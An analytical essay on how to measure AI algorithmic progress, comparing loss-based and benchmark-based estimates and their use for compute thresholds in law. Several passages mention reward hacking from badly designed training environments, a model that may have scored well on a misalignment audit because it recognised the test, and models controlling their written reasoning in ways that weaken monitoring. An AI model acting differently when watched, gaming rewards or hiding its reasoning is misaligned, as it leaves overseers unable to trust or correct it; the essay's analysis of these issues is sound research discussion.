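Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and the post acknowledges that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. The objection therefore succeeds against a limit on loss alone, but not against one that also includes tests of the finished model. Larsen and colleagues also think perplexity limits could be one part of a larger system. They analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and think it would be good, though less good than other proposals.

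This answer doesn't make loss a better measure of usefulness, since people use finished models. Ranking GPT-4.5 above o3 makes sense only if GPT-4.5 is more useful, which it might be for some purposes. A large model that has wide knowledge and answers without a long wait could be better for writing or conversation. An index built largely from mathematics and programming tests would hardly reflect that advantage, and loss would reflect it only by accident.

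### Making the loss look worse

If developers faced a limit on how low a model's loss could be, they would have a reason to report a higher loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but there is no limit to how capable it could be.

Even a mild version of this trick would raise the average loss by about 0.03, which is the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's better unreleased model. Suppose that one token in a thousand of the test text contains a Z, and that the developer trains the model to give each of these tokens a probability of one in ten trillion. The loss on each is then about 30, which adds about 0.03 when averaged over all the tokens.

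An auditor who could see the loss on every token would catch this immediately. The methods Kaplan lists, as reported by 机器之心, don't have to weaken the finished model, and they are harder to catch because developers could have legitimate reasons to use them. Besides the changes to the learning rate and training objectives mentioned earlier, developers could switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines many tokens together instead of predicting them one at a time, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text.

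Kaplan also argues that such manipulation would do a developer almost no harm, because neither customers nor employees care directly about loss. To get a lower index score, a developer would have to make its product worse or deliberately lie, and auditors could expose a lie more easily. This contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because a reasoning model's score depends on how long it reasons and which tools it has. A developer could therefore report results from a configuration that scores poorly, without changing the product. Both companies have promised to admit independent evaluators, who could look for either kind of manipulation.

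Developers had no obvious reason to make their loss look worse between 2012 and 2023, the years that Ho and colleagues' loss-based estimate covers. They did have a reason to make benchmark scores look better, since high scores attract customers. Incentives are therefore more likely to have distorted past benchmark-based estimates than past loss-based ones. A future legal limit on loss could reverse this by giving developers a reason to hide improvements in loss, and published losses would then be a much less reliable record of progress.

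### Would a limit lead to more reinforcement learning?

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller, cheaper base models with much more intensive reinforcement learning. They might even move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models train on. A badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. Kaplan connects some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

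To support the claim that better pretraining is safer, Kaplan compares four models that went through post-training together. An automated audit gave them these scores for misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from weakest to strongest base model | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

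We would expect this order if Kaplan's argument is right, but four models from one company are weak evidence. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit.

Better pretraining may also make models harder to monitor. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that it has made models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. This weakens one of OpenAI's main safety methods, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kaplan accepts the problem and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But Kaplan expects better pretraining to also improve the models that watch for misbehaviour, and considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater danger. Neither company has published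 evidence that settles which risk is larger.

### Testing both measures against practical use

Very little evidence connects either measure to useful work. Raschka says that log-perplexity still correlates well with perceived real-world performance, but this is an impression that Raschka hasn't backed with a test. Ivanov's regression predicts ECI scores well from perplexity and release date, but this only connects loss to benchmark scores.

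Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some predict the scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict an intermediate measure, which is either a common factor behind many benchmark results, similar to a capability index, or a rating based on human comparisons of models. None of the six uses loss, and the outcome they predict is also a benchmark score.

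METR's time horizon is closer to practical use, because its tasks resemble pieces of real software work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

A benchmark index seems to track the time horizon better than loss does. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. Judging by loss alone, one would have expected OpenAI's models to stagnate while models in general were learning to complete much longer tasks.

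This comparison is rough because it rests on one change of pace in each trend, and because the loss figures come from a single company while the other two trends follow the best model from any developer. The ECI and time-horizon trends also sped up by different factors. They should have sped up by the same factor if every extra point on the ECI lengthened the time horizon by the same percentage.

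The time horizon also isn't an independent check on the index. Both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning trains models on tasks like these. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. An index will then exaggerate progress in much ordinary work, such as judging whether a plan makes sense.

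The choice of index matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and other agentic tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. If that's right, Anthropic's index is more useful to a company that wants help with programming, and Epoch AI's is more useful to a mathematician.

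Figures on accepted code and productivity are closer still to practical use, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos increased the lines of code merged (accepted into a project) eightfold. Self-reported productivity gains were about fourfold for Claude Mythos Preview and about twofold in a METR study, and both reports advise great caution. Merged code can grow faster than useful output if models write longer programs or people use them for work that wasn't worth doing before. In a survey that Anthropic published, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

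Better access to evidence doesn't remove the difficulty. METR saw a lot of confidential evidence when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A proper test would collect the base-model loss, the index score and a practical result for the same set of models, such as the share of a model's code changes that project maintainers accept. Researchers could then use some of the models to fit the relationship between each measure and the practical result, and check which measure better predicts that result for the remaining models. Open-weight models would make this feasible, since anyone can measure their loss. For now, the best argument for capability indices is that they test the finished model, including its reasoning and tools.

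### Can one efficiency number cover every improvement?

Both kinds of estimate express improvements as savings in training compute. Steven Byrnes doubts that this works for all of them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides improvements into five kinds:

| Improvement | Examples | Effect on training efficiency, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | Mixture-of-experts designs, better optimisers | Probably less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and better settings for it |
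| Longer context | Attention methods that need less memory | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster attention code, lower-precision arithmetic | Often large, but with a ceiling |
| Better data | Text written by experts, synthetic text, distillation | Real, but of unknown size |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning, image input, tools | Not really measurable as efficiency |

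A 10-fold gain since 2018 is only about 30% a year. Hardware optimisation can't make up the difference for long, because chip utilisation can't exceed 100% and numerical precision can't fall below one bit. Much of this optimisation also only keeps efficiency from falling as developers connect more chips, so it doesn't appear as progress in estimates based on the number of operations.

Byrnes uses this list to question a widely quoted guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2025, Amodei put the gain from better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware at perhaps fourfold a year. Byrnes takes this to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, even if progress was slower at first, and can't find enough inventions to account for it. Double counting may explain the gap. Suppose a developer keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and utilization drops to 40% because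 the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. If the developer counts their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at 60%, it has counted the same improvement twice.

This is a useful warning about any estimate that a company doesn't explain, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. Amodei can see data that outsiders can't, and some of the gains may come from private training data. Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models and to feeling odd about lecturing Amodei on the subject.

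Byrnes's last category matters most for useful capability. Some of these improvements can be given an efficiency number, as Davidson and colleagues did for tools and step-by-step reasoning, but the number changes completely from task to task. No amount of training compute will enable a text-only model to describe a photograph, so the gain from image input is infinite for that task. The gain may be zero for a word problem, and averaging the two would be meaningless.

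Loss on ordinary text misses most of this category, while a benchmark-based estimate counts part of it as an equivalent increase in compute. A rate of 16-fold a year therefore partly reflects models doing things their predecessors couldn't do at any realistic scale, and doesn't mean that training has become 16 times as efficient in the ordinary sense. Better data is an intermediate case, because Byrnes expects it to improve benchmark results and practical applications but probably not perplexity.

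### Matching the estimate to the question

The suitable estimate depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Suitable estimate | Error from using the other |
|---|---|---|
| How much will the next pretraining run improve a base model? | Loss-based, from one developer's models on the same text | A benchmark-based rate includes gains from post-training and reasoning, so the forecast is too optimistic |
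| When will an existing capability become cheap to copy? | Benchmark-based catch-up rate, including distillation | A loss-based rate gives a date that is too late |
| What compute threshold should a law set? | Benchmark-based catch-up rate for the capabilities that concern lawmakers | A loss-based rate makes the threshold look adequate for too long |
| How much could AI speed up its own research? | Benchmark-based frontier progress on research tasks at fixed compute, along with direct measures of AI's share of the work | A loss-based rate leaves out gains from reinforcement learning |

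Suppose a developer plans to use ten times as much compute for pretraining next year. If better methods add a factor of 3, effective compute grows 30-fold. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, the gap between the loss and its floor then shrinks by about 40%. With the benchmark-based factor of 16, effective compute would grow 160-fold and the gap would shrink by 53%, a reduction the base model probably wouldn't achieve.

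Copying is different because a later developer can use every available shortcut. The catch-up rate can be used to estimate how much training compute the copy will need, but estimating the cost of running it requires a price-based rate.

The assumed rate of progress strongly affects how long a compute threshold will cover a dangerous capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models, according to 机器之心, and Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the compute it needs would drop below 10²⁵ in about two years at a threefold annual reduction, in ten months at 16-fold, and in less than seven months at 60-fold.

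If algorithms improve at the faster estimated rates, any fixed compute threshold will soon be out of date. Kaplan also considers the compute of a single training run a much worse guide to capability than loss. A law could lower the threshold regularly, or also cover any model that reaches a certain score on tests of dangerous abilities.

Choosing an estimate takes the most care when modeling self-accelerating research. A catch-up rate is too high for this purpose because it counts cheaper copies of existing models as progress, and copying doesn't produce a more capable researcher. Loss is too narrow a measure because much of a language model's skill at running experiments and fixing code comes from reinforcement learning. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely, arguing that agentic coding matters more than mathematics for starting a feedback loop.

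These models also need an estimate of how much of the research AI is already doing, which no efficiency estimate includes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this share directly, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, and similar figures from OpenAI would help explain why. If AI had been doing little of the pretraining research, a backlog of human ideas would be the more likely cause.
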